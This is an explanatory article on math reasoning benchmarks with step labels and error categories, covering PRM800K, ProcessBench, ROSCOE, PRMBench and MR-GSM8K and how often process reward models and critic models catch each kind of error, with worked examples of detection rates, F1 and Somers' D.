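# Error categories in step-labelled math reasoning benchmarks, and how often verifiers catch each one

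## Step labels, error categories and how detection is measured

Language models usually solve a math problem by writing out steps that end in an answer. Checking only the answer misses many errors, since a wrong step can still lead to the right answer, so researchers have built datasets that label individual steps. A *step label* records whether a step is acceptable. Some datasets also give each wrong step or flawed solution an *error category*, such as a calculation error or a missing condition.

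People use these datasets mostly to test *verifiers*, systems that judge the steps of a solution. It is hard to tell from the results whether verifiers catch arithmetic slips more or less often than logical and conceptual errors. PRM800K and ProcessBench, two of the best-known datasets, have step labels but no error categories, and most of the data that does have categories comes from errors inserted on purpose.

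### One problem, four ways to get it wrong

Here is a small word problem. A shop sells notebooks at 4 dollars each and takes 25% off any order of ten or more. Maya buys 12 notebooks and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get?

1. Twelve notebooks at 4 dollars cost 48 dollars.
2. The order has at least ten notebooks, so the discount applies.
3. The discount is 25% of 48, which is 12 dollars.
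4. Maya pays 48 − 12 = 36 dollars.
5. Her change is 50 − 36 = 14 dollars.

Each row below spoils this solution in one place and lets the rest follow from there.

| Kind of error | What changes | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Step 3 becomes "25% of 48 is 14 dollars" | 16 |
| Logical error | Step 2 becomes "the 50-dollar note covers the full 48 dollars, so the discount does not apply" | 2 |
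| Conceptual error | Step 3 becomes "25% off means 25 dollars off" | 27 |
| Missing condition | Steps 2 and 3 vanish, and step 4 becomes "Maya pays 48 dollars" | 2 |

In the logical error, both facts are true (the note does cover 48 dollars), but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The conceptual error is a misunderstanding of what a percentage is, and every subtraction after it is correct. In the missing-condition error, no written inference is false, so the label has to go on the first step that needed the missing condition. The boundaries between categories are also unclear, and a labeller in a hurry could easily file "25 dollars off" under calculation errors.

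After the arithmetic slip, step 4 reads 48 − 14 = 34 and step 5 reads 50 − 34 = 16. Both subtractions are correct, but they give the wrong results for Maya. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition proofs, counts any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, which makes three wrong steps here. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the status of such later steps as debatable and labels only the *first error*, the earliest wrong step in the solution. Under the *Hard2Verify* rule, a detection rate for "arithmetic errors" could include steps 4 and 5, even though their arithmetic is correct.

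### How a verifier reaches its verdicts

This literature uses two kinds of verifier. The first, a *process reward model* (PRM), is trained to score each step of a solution for correctness. It passes steps that score at or above a threshold and flags the rest as wrong. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a common way to choose the threshold, in which experimenters try many values and keep the one that gives a model its best F1 score (a combined measure, defined below).

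A threshold that works well for one set of problems may work badly for another. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for two PRMs on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and used it for all the problem sets. When they retuned it for the Olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B, one of the two PRMs, passed 48.1% of the correct solutions, up from 31.9%, and located first errors about as often as before (18.9%, compared with 17.9%).

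*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores that the PRM ReasonEval-7B gave to a 16-step solution about a product of cosines. Steps 8 to 15 are labelled "wrong" because the solution switches to a formula for sums of sines, though its final answer is correct. On a scale of 0 to 100, the PRM gave 20.5 to step 4, which is correct, and 73.6 to step 8, the first error, so any threshold that flags step 8 also flags step 4.

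A *critic model* is a general language model prompted to judge a solution step by step. Depending on the prompt, it returns either a yes or no for every step or only the number of the first wrong step, with −1 for a clean solution. It has no threshold, but changing the wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that the open-source models they tested called nearly every solution correct when simply asked for a verdict, but called most solutions wrong when warned about possible errors. Those were small models of the LLaMA-2 generation, and the verdicts of the commercial models in the same test changed much less.

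PRMs and critic models have since become harder to tell apart. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains PRMs that write "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, and one version writes a rationale first. These PRMs look a lot like critic models with special training.

### Detection, false alarms and two scores called F1

Every verdict on a step falls into one of four boxes. Treat "wrong step" as the thing to find, and write TP for wrong steps that the verifier flags, FN for wrong steps that it passes, FP for correct steps that it flags, and TN for correct steps that it passes. The *detection rate*, also known as recall, is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct steps that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that fall on steps that really are wrong. The table works these out for the cosine solution at three possible thresholds, from the scores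 that Song and colleagues print. (The threshold of 50 reproduces the 56.2% accuracy they report for this solution; the other two are there for comparison.)

| Measure | Formula | Threshold 50 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 3/8 = 37.5% | 5/8 = 62.5% | 8/8 = 100% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/8 = 25% | 4/8 = 50% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 3/5 = 60% | 5/9 = 55.6% | 8/14 = 57.1% |
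| F1 | 2 × precision × detection / (precision + detection) | 46.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| Balanced F1 | 2 × detection × (1 − false alarm) / (detection + 1 − false alarm) | 50% | 55.6% | 40% |

The last two rows give different best thresholds. *F1* usually means the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and here it is highest at the threshold of 80, where the verifier flags 14 of 16 steps. Precision stays decent under such indiscriminate flagging because half the steps in this solution are wrong. Balanced F1 replaces precision with the share of correct steps that pass, so indiscriminate flagging lowers it. ProcessBench reports balanced F1 simply as "F1", as Pandit and colleagues point out in a footnote, so F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable.

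Precision also depends on the proportion of wrong steps in the data. Suppose a verifier detects 50% of wrong steps and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its precision is 83% if half of all steps are wrong, but only 36% if one step in ten is wrong.

Names for the detection rate also vary. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) follows the convention above. *Hard2Verify* treats correct steps as the "positive" class, so its true negative rate is the detection rate. PRMBench calls the same quantity "negative accuracy".

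*First-error accuracy* is the fraction of flawed solutions in which the verifier's first flag falls on the labelled first error. ReasonEval-7B fails on the cosine solution at all three thresholds because its first flag comes at step 4 or earlier.

### Why a category's detection rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it

Only wrong steps have an error category, so a table of detection rates by category does not measure how often a verifier flags correct steps. A verifier that flagged every step would score 100% in every category.

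Some verifiers report an error in almost every correct solution. On GSM8K, Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located the first error in 44.4% of flawed solutions, compared with 35.7% for the much larger Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct. But the small model passed only 6.2% of the fully correct solutions, while the large one passed 96.9%. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of these two rates, was 10.9 for the small model and 52.2 for the large one.

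The same thing happens within a single category. On PRMBench solutions with redundant steps inserted, Song and colleagues found nearly equal detection rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (70.1%) and GPT-4o (70.4%). But R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accepted only 29.4% of the correct steps, so it flagged 70.6% of them, about as often as it flagged redundant ones, and wasn't usefully detecting redundancy. GPT-4o also flagged many correct steps (33.5%), but the gap between its two rates is evidence of detection.

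PRMBench allows this comparison because each of its categories has its own set of solutions, which include correct steps. In a dataset that pools its categories, they all share one false-alarm rate. Precision by category can't be calculated there unless the verifier names a category for each step it flags, because false alarms otherwise can't be assigned to a category.

Verifiers also commonly fail in the other direction, by accepting wrong steps. On the proofs in *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker critic models passed nearly every step, so their detection rates fell towards zero. Differences between categories are then small, because the rates being compared are all low.

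### One overall rate, many possible mixes

Most papers give one detection rate for all errors together. It is a weighted sum of the rates for the categories:

R = Σ pₖ × rₖ

Here pₖ is the share of all errors that are in category k, rₖ is the detection rate for that category, and the shares add up to 1. The formula is exact if every error has one category, because pₖ × rₖ is the number of detected errors in category k divided by the number of all errors. The rates below are invented and are for one verifier on two datasets.

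| Category | Detection rate | Share in dataset A | Share in dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Logical error | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Conceptual error | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Missing condition | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Overall** | | **67%** | **40%** |

The verifier's overall detection rate is respectable on A and poor on B, even though it catches each kind of error equally often in both, because the two datasets contain different mixes of errors. If its detection rates for the kinds of error were reversed, its overall rate would be higher on B.

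An overall detection rate doesn't determine the rate for each category, even when the shares are known, because it gives one equation with four unknowns. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM that located 53.1% of first errors on GSM8K and only 29.8% on Omni-MATH, another Olympiad-level set. Harder problems may produce more of the kinds of error that this PRM misses. Alternatively, every kind of error may be harder to spot because the mathematics is harder, or because the solutions are longer and have more steps that the PRM could wrongly flag. Without error categories, we can't tell which of these explains the drop.

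Comparing two datasets with different mixes of error categories would help only if each rₖ were the same in both, and there is reason to doubt that. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues compared three verifiers on this point, and all three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by the stronger models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study does not sort errors into categories, so some of that difference may come from the models making different mixes of errors.

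### Noticing, locating, naming and correcting

"Error detection" can mean several tasks, and papers often report them side by side. Li and colleagues distinguish four tasks and score each by how often the model's output matches the reference. The last column gives their results for GPT-4 on altered GSM8K solutions. These results are from 2024, so they are outdated as a measure of what models can do.

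| Task | What the model must output | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether the solution contains any error | 0.930 |
| Locating | The number of the first wrong step | 0.843 |
| Naming | The category of that error, from a list of nine | 0.516 |
| Correcting | The right final answer | 0.883 |

GPT-4 corrected far more errors than it could categorize. A plausible reason is that a model can correct a solution by solving the problem again, without classifying the error. A low score for naming a category is therefore not evidence of a low detection rate for that category. The 0.930 detection rate was measured only on solutions that contain an error, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

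A score can depend more on the task than on the verifier. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 89.5 for judging whether a whole solution was sound and 69.7 for locating the first error. The form of the request also affected scores for locating the first error. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no" as the answer, instead of asking directly for the first wrong step, gpt-oss-20B's score rose from 45.3 to 57.8, while the score for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

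### Where the errors come from

An *injected error* is one that a rule or a language model deliberately put into a correct solution. Its category is known because it was chosen in advance. A *natural error* is one that a model made while trying to solve the problem. Experts have to categorize it afterwards, which takes time, and they may disagree. Injection makes detection rates by category easier to measure, but Pandit and colleagues warn that injected errors may not resemble natural ones.

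## ROSCOE: nine error labels for reasoning chains

In December 2022, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues at Meta published *ROSCOE*, which included an early list of error categories for reasoning written by language models. They wanted to automatically score *reasoning chains*, their name for solutions written out in steps, without relying on whether the final answer was right. To test such scores, they needed chains with known errors, so they drew up nine error labels. Their tests covered commonsense questions and logic puzzles as well as math, and only one of the nine labels is specific to math.

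### The nine labels

ROSCOE bases its labels on natural errors in model-written explanations. The researchers had GPT-3 explain its answers to logic and commonsense questions, added explanations from earlier work, and noted whatever conflicted with the problem or with the rest of the chain. The examples below are shortened from the paper.

| Label | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A wrong calculation | 20 × 20 = 40 |
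| Commonsense | A gap in general knowledge, such as how to compute a velocity | Jordan's wife does 5 of the 10 diaper changes, and the chain gives Jordan 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Coherency | Steps that contradict each other or don't hang together | All the graphite is inside the reactor, and some of it is outside |
| Factuality | A detail that doesn't match the problem | Anakin's 10 fish become Locsin's |
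| Hallucination | Information that the problem doesn't give and that is irrelevant or wrong | Two vegetarian meals contain 2 ounces of meat |
| Missing step | A gap that keeps the chain from the right answer | The chain counts legs, but the question asks for pairs of legs |
| Redundancy | True information that the answer doesn't need | Rules about round things, when the problem already states the answer |
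| Repetition | A paraphrase of an earlier step | The chain gives Parker's 120 pieces of gum twice |
| Grammar | Faulty or odd language | "He eats 4 pieces of gum a day and lasts 30 days" |

The last three labels, grammar, redundancy and repetition, can all apply to a correct solution. Grammar errors affect style, while redundancy and repetition make a solution longer than it needs to be. PRMBench also has a category for redundant steps. ROSCOE's other six labels concern correctness, although hallucination also covers material that is merely irrelevant.

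None of the nine labels is called "logical" or "conceptual". The closest label to a logical error is coherency, especially as the human judges later applied it, because their question also covered conclusions without enough support. Conceptual errors mostly have to go under commonsense, but the fit is loose. In the diaper example, adding where one should subtract could just as well be faulty logic.

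### Altered solutions and judged solutions

The first kind of test data consists of correct reference solutions with injected errors. Golovneva and colleagues wrote 12 rules for altering a solution and applied them to half of the chains in each of six datasets. Eight rules work on any text. They repeat a step, remove one, swap steps, shuffle all the steps, negate a step, insert a step from another chain, damage the grammar, or replace a named entity. The other four are for math. They replace one number or one operation, or shuffle all the numbers or all the operations.

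These last four rules do not correspond exactly to the arithmetic label. In the notebook problem's step "25% of 48 is 12 dollars", replacing the 12 with 17 creates an arithmetic error. Replacing the 25 with 40 also makes the equation false, but the step now has the wrong shop discount, which is a factuality error. The researchers meant the four rules to imitate arithmetic, commonsense, factuality and hallucination errors together, so any result for "arithmetic" injections applies to this mixture.

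Three of the six datasets are mathematical. MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, AQUA has about 98,000 algebra word problems, and ASDIV has 2,305 word problems whose solutions are single equations. ASDIV can't test repetition, step order or missing steps because each solution has only one step.

The second kind of data is model-written chains with natural errors. Five expert judges rated each chain as a whole and answered yes-or-no questions about its errors. Crowd workers had not done this accurately, even when paid an average of more than 30 dollars an hour. The experts needed about two and a half minutes per chain. For arithmetic, they had instructions to consider each step in isolation, so follow-on steps like 4 and 5 in the notebook example would not count as errors.

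The judges reviewed 200 chains for GSM8K problems and 765 chains from four datasets of reading comprehension and everyday inference. The table gives the number of chains with each label, and a chain can have several labels.

| Label | GSM8K (200 chains) | Other four datasets (765 chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | 315 |
| Commonsense | 58 | 27 |
| Coherency | 57 | 102 |
| Factuality | 56 | 109 |
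| Redundancy | 13 | 73 |
| Hallucination | 8 | 19 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 3 |
| Grammar | 4 | 27 |
| Repetition | 2 | 8 |

Arithmetic errors are rare even in the math chains. This may be partly because GSM8K's markup allows a calculator to fill in the result of an equation, and the chains that Golovneva and colleagues print contain that markup. Seven chains are very few for measuring how well any method detects arithmetic errors.

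Some of the labels are also debatable. In one GSM8K problem, Rory orders two subs, two bags of chips and two cookies, but the chain adds up the price of only one of each. The judges called this a factuality error. It could equally count as a missing condition or a missing step (the doubling).

### How the scores work

ROSCOE has 18 scores, each of which gives a whole chain a number, with higher numbers for better chains. They do not flag individual steps, so they are cruder than the PRMs and critic models of the previous section. They fall into four families:

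- *Semantic alignment* scores compare individual steps, or single words within them, with the sentences of the problem or with other steps.
- *Semantic similarity* scores mostly compare whole texts, such as the full chain with the full problem. One of them, Repetition-Step, instead looks for two steps that are nearly the same.
- *Logical inference* scores use an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts another. Self-Consistency is 1 minus the highest contradiction probability between any two steps, and Source-Consistency does the same for the steps and the problem.
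- *Language coherence* scores measure fluency, with GPT-2 estimating how predictable the text is and a classifier judging its grammar.

The first two families rely on embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are similar. For a step hᵢ and a problem s with sentences sⱼ, the alignment is

r-align(hᵢ → s) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

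ROSCOE matches each step to its most similar sentence and rescales the similarity to lie between 0 and 1. Faithfulness-Step is the average of these scores over all the steps.

Suppose the five steps of the correct notebook solution have best cosines of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 (invented numbers). Their alignments are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.75, which average to a score of 0.82. If step 3 gives the discount as 14 dollars instead of 12, only one number changes, so its cosine might fall from 0.60 to 0.58, lowering the score to 0.818. If we instead insert "The bear visits the cow", a sentence that one of the rules inserted into a logic puzzle, the new step might have a cosine of 0 and an alignment of 0.5, lowering the six-step average to 0.767. This kind of score drops far more for a change of topic than for a wrong sum. *Rescorer*, a later paper on combining such scores, says that methods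 built on BERT, an older language model, have the same weakness and may give similar scores to right and wrong reasoning.

Golovneva and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning the embedding model to place each problem close to its correct solution and far from an altered version of that solution. The altered versions came from the training portions of the diagnostic datasets, so the model was trained on the same kinds of alteration that it later faced in the test. The researchers also report results for two off-the-shelf embedding models, so readers can see how much the fine-tuning helped.

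### Somers' D

ROSCOE's results are values of Somers' D, a measure of how well one quantity orders another. With X as the yes-or-no indicator of an error and Y as the score, the definition is

D = τ(X, Y) / τ(X, X)

where τ is Kendall's tau: the number of pairs of chains that X and Y put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. (The sign here is set so that a positive D means flawed chains get lower scores.)

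For a yes-or-no indicator this becomes much simpler, because only pairs of one flawed and one sound chain matter. Let *a* be the number of such pairs in which the sound chain scores higher, *b* the number in which the flawed chain scores higher, and *t* the number of ties. Then τ(X, Y) is (a − b) divided by the number of all pairs, τ(X, X) is (a + b + t) divided by the same number, and

D = (a − b) / (a + b + t)

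The AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random sound chain scores above a random flawed one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (a + t/2) / (a + b + t)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2a + t − a − b − t) / (a + b + t), which is D, so D = 2 × AUC − 1. A D of 0.51 means the metric ranks a flawed chain below a sound one about 76% of the time. A D of 0 means the metric is no better than chance, and a negative D means flawed chains tend to score higher.

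Somers' D takes false alarms into account but doesn't give the detection rate at any particular threshold, so ROSCOE's numbers can't go in the same column as PRMBench's. Only the order of the categories can be compared, and only roughly.

### Injected errors: repetition is easy, a missing step is hard

In the main results for MATH, the embedding-based families reach a D of 0.92 to 0.95, while the contradiction scores reach 0.33. Each figure is the maximum over all the rules, and the appendix shows that every value above 0.9 is for repeated steps. The table below gives the best embedding-based score for each of nine rules on MATH, computed without the reference solution.

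| Rule | Fine-tuned embeddings | Off-the-shelf embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a step | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Negate a step | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Replace one operation | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Shuffle all steps | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Replace one number | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Shuffle all operations | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Swap steps | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Shuffle all numbers | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Remove a step | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Detecting repetition requires no understanding of mathematics, because two copies of a step have the same embedding. With fine-tuning, the four arithmetic rules (0.52 to 0.76) are about level with the two rules that disturb the order of steps, which stand in for coherency errors, and far above the rule that removes a step. Results on AQUA follow a similar pattern at a lower level, with 0.34 to 0.59 for the arithmetic rules and no significant positive result for a removed step with the fine-tuned embeddings.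 Golovneva and colleagues note that their reference-free scores do not consistently identify missing steps.

In the right-hand column, embeddings that were not fine-tuned on the rules do little better than chance on arithmetic, and the large gap between arithmetic and missing steps disappears. The fine-tuned model may have learned how numbers in a problem relate to equations, as the researchers suspect happened on ASDIV, but it may also have learned what a tampered solution looks like. The MATH results don't distinguish between these explanations.

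ASDIV provides some evidence that ROSCOE's results don't depend entirely on the fine-tuned embeddings. The contradiction score between chain and problem doesn't use them, and it reached 0.76 or 0.77 for three of the four arithmetic rules (0.50 for shuffled operations). But ASDIV's solutions are single equations, and the same score reached only 0.12 to 0.34 on the longer solutions in MATH.

### Natural errors: lower scores and small samples

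On the judged GSM8K chains, the best values for the embedding-based families range from 0.39 to 0.64, depending on the family and the embedding model. Each value is a maximum over error labels, and the next table shows the labels separately. Its last column is for scores that compare the chain with a correct human-written solution.

| Label | Chains with the error | Best D without reference | Best D with reference |
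|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 13 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Hallucination | 8 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Missing step | 81 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Factuality | 56 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Commonsense | 58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Coherency | 57 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Repetition is absent because only two chains have it. Self-Consistency reached a D of 0.98 on those two, but with so few errors the result is not statistically significant.

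The third column is weak evidence that arithmetic errors are easier to catch than missing steps, and much easier than coherency errors. The 0.56 for arithmetic comes from Repetition-Step, which measures whether two steps resemble each other and never checks a calculation. It is also the best of many scores tried on the same seven chains. A standard approximation for the sampling error of an AUC gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.97 for this D, without correcting for the choice of the best score. Another score went strongly the other way, with a D of −0.70, because GPT-2 rated the chains with arithmetic errors as *more* fluent than the rest.

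The comparison group for each label is every chain without that particular error, so it includes many chains with other errors. A metric that responds to errors in general can therefore get a respectable D for a category it doesn't specifically detect, or a poor D because the comparison chains are flawed too.

With a reference solution, the score for missing steps rises from 0.35 to 0.90, making them the easiest category to detect, presumably because a step in the reference now has no counterpart in the chain. Arithmetic and coherency errors end up almost equal. So how hard a category is to detect depends on what the verifier can compare the solution with. The same comparison on injected errors is nearly meaningless, because the unaltered chains are identical to the reference and any score that registers a difference can separate them from the altered ones. Many of the reference-based scores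 there are exactly 1.0.

### No threshold that works everywhere

A metric with a high D can still be hard to use as a detector. Golovneva and colleagues found that when a metric suited the error, altered and unaltered chains had clearly different scores within one dataset, but the scores shifted between datasets. For repeated steps, a threshold of about 0.95 on the similarity between chain and problem works on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions. On EQASC, another question-answering set, the same threshold would flag almost every chain, including the unaltered ones. Zheng and colleagues had a related problem with PRMs when they applied a threshold from GSM8K to harder problems.

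*Rescorer* criticises ROSCOE for producing many scores instead of one, which makes it difficult to rank or filter solutions, and describes language models as an alternative kind of verifier that is more expensive to run. Prompted critic models and trained PRMs have since replaced the 2022 metrics. However, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, report that language models had trouble locating the first wrong step even when given a correct solution. Newer models may do better.

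ROSCOE's error labels have stayed in use longer than its scores, and the nine categories that Li and colleagues use for their injected errors are partly based on them. But researchers have not agreed on one list. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) describe the criteria for judging reasoning as highly unstandardized and propose four broad ones: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. Another version of the survey has "factuality" in place of "groundedness".

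## PRM800K and MR-GSM8K: human step labels without fixed error categories

Human annotators labelled PRM800K and MR-GSM8K, two math datasets from 2023, without a fixed list of error labels like the one ROSCOE's judges used. PRM800K includes a verdict on each step, while MR-GSM8K includes the position of the first error and a written reason for it. Both datasets contain natural errors, so they would be good for comparing arithmetic slips with logical and conceptual errors. But there appear to be no published detection rates by error category for either dataset.

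### Three verdicts on a step

PRM800K comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), which compared reward models trained on final answers with those trained on step labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, one step per line, and human labellers marked the steps as positive, neutral or negative. The examples below use the notebook problem.

| Label | Rule in the labelling instructions | Example |
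|---|---|---|
| Positive | Correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify, and moves the solution forward | "Twelve notebooks at 4 dollars cost 48 dollars" |
| Neutral | The same, but without progress | "Maya pays with a 50-dollar note" |
| Negative | Everything else | "25% of 48 is 14 dollars" |

A negative step is therefore not always false. Under these rules, a labeller could mark a correct result as negative because it skips pages of working and can't easily be verified. The neutral label is also less clear-cut than in the table. In the main text of their paper, Lightman and colleagues describe it as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading statement or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The neutral label may therefore cover both harmless filler and doubtful steps.

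Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 control problems into each round and removed labellers whose labelling quality fell too far.

### Why labelling stopped at the first error

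In the first phase, labellers judged several versions of each step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one. If every version was negative, they could write their own. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. The phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

In the second phase, labellers worked through complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues say this made the comparison with final-answer training more straightforward and limited the labelling work, since checking a solution without an answer key means finding its first mistake anyway. Altogether they collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding quality-control labels and steps that labellers couldn't finish, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remain.

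For the second phase, the researchers looked for "convincing" failures, solutions that their current best PRM scored highly despite a wrong final answer, and they retrained the PRM between rounds. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase end in a correct answer. This selection probably changed the mix of errors, so sorting PRM800K's errors into categories would over-represent the kinds that the PRM tended to miss. For example, if the PRM easily caught arithmetic slips, solutions with such slips would get low scores and labellers would rarely see them.

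### What happens to a neutral step

A PRM trained on PRM800K predicts the probability that each step is positive, neutral or negative. To get a single score, the experimenter has to count neutral as either positive or negative. Suppose a PRM rates a redundant step 0.5 positive, 0.4 neutral and 0.1 negative (invented numbers). The step scores 0.9 if neutral counts as positive and 0.5 if it counts as negative, so a threshold of 0.7 would pass it in the first case and flag it in the second.

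Lightman and colleagues counted neutral labels as positive, after testing both options on 500 held-out problems. For each problem, the PRM chose the highest-scoring of 1,860 candidate solutions. When a solution's score was the product of its step scores, the chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2% of problems with neutral as positive and 77.4% with neutral as negative. When the score was the lowest step score, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively.

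How neutral labels are counted hardly matters for picking a solution with the right answer, but this is weak evidence about flagging individual steps, because a good solution can contain redundant steps. Counting neutral as positive trains a PRM to accept such steps. This could lower its detection rate for redundancy on PRMBench, which reuses PRM800K solutions.

### Four errors, two label patterns

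The four spoiled notebook solutions from the first section show how much a verdict alone leaves out. Under the second-phase rules, they would be labelled as follows.

| Kind of error | Labels |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | positive, positive, negative |
| Conceptual error | positive, positive, negative |
| Logical error | positive, negative |
| Missing condition | positive, negative |

The labels don't distinguish an arithmetic slip from a misunderstanding of percentages, or a bad inference from a forgotten discount. They also stop at the first negative step, so a later, unrelated error isn't labelled.

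Lightman and colleagues describe a few errors that their PRM caught or missed. It caught a slip in which 91 divided by 3 became 31, and it caught the formula for a difference of squares applied to x⁴ + 4, which is a sum. It missed a probability solution that counted only half the ways to exchange two balls, and a line of algebra in which the solver subtracted 12x from only the left side of an equation. Both the caught and the missed errors include a mechanical slip and a mistake in reasoning, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often the PRM catches either kind.

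### MR-GSM8K: a reason for every first error

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, December 2023) tests language models as teachers instead of students. The model gets a problem and a solution, and has to judge whether the solution is correct and, if it isn't, find the first wrong step and explain the error. "MR" stands for meta-reasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The benchmark has 2,999 solutions to three kinds of question, all based on GSM8K.

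| Kind of question | What the solver has to do | Correct solutions | Flawed solutions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Solve the word problem as it stands | 693 | 725 | 7.0 |
| Program of thought | Solve it by writing code | 113 | 109 | 6.5 |
| Reversed | Find a hidden number in the problem, given the answer | 622 | 737 | 11.3 |
| Total | | 1,428 | 1,571 | 8.3 |

In a reversed version of the notebook problem, Maya would pay with an X-dollar note and get 14 dollars in change, and the solver would have to find X.

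All the solutions in MR-GSM8K come from MetaMath-7B, a small model specialised in math. Zeng and colleagues ran it with enough randomness that about half of its answers were wrong. They acknowledge that other models and people may make different kinds of errors.

Annotators recorded whether each solution was correct, the number of its first wrong step and the reason for the error. A solution with the right answer but faulty reasoning counted as flawed. Two annotators labelled each solution, a supervisor reviewed their disagreements, and half of the labelled solutions were checked again. The scheme borrows PRM800K's three labels but uses a different criterion, marking a step negative if it leaves the path to the correct answer. Annotators were told not to count a redundant step as an error unless it caused one.

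### The MR-Score, worked through

The first of the benchmark's three scores is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the model's verdicts on whole solutions match the annotators':

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MR-GSM8K's first score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well a model separates correct solutions from flawed ones. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a model gets about 0 if it guesses randomly or gives every solution the same verdict. The second score is first-error accuracy, the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies the first wrong step. The third is the share in which it also explains the error correctly, so it can't exceed the second.

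GPT-4-Turbo's results serve as an example. The counts below are worked back from the published percentages, and a flawed solution is the thing to find, as in the first section. (The paper treats correct solutions as the positive class, but swapping the classes doesn't change the MCC.)

- GPT-4-Turbo flagged 1,442 of the 1,571 flawed solutions (TP) and passed 129 (FN).
- It passed 993 of the 1,428 correct solutions (TN) and flagged 435 (FP).
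- MCC = (1,442 × 993 − 435 × 129) / √(1,877 × 1,571 × 1,428 × 1,122) = 0.633
- It found the first wrong step in 767 flawed solutions, or 48.8%.
- It also gave an acceptable reason in 727 of them, or 46.3% of all flawed solutions.

The MR-Score is a weighted sum of the three, with a negative MCC counted as 0. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *MR-GSM8K*, describe trying weights in steps of 0.1 and keeping those that best separated the models. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the published scores:

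0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 = 50.45

The published figure is 50.5.

With these weights, 80% of the MR-Score comes from flawed solutions alone, so false alarms lower it only slightly. Llama3-8B flagged 98.3% of the flawed solutions and 96.8% of the correct ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups (an MCC of 5.1, where 100 is perfect). DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL distinguished them much better, with an MCC of 30.4. Llama3-8B still has the higher MR-Score, 17.2 compared with 11.6, because it more often identified the right step.

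### From noticing an error to explaining it

The table gives results for models of 2023 and 2024 without worked examples in the prompt. All figures are percentages except the MR-Score.

| Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | First error located | Error also explained | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93.8 | 83.7 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 83.0 | 32.4 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
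| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.8 | 30.5 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| o1-preview | 96.8 | 10.7 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 70.7 |

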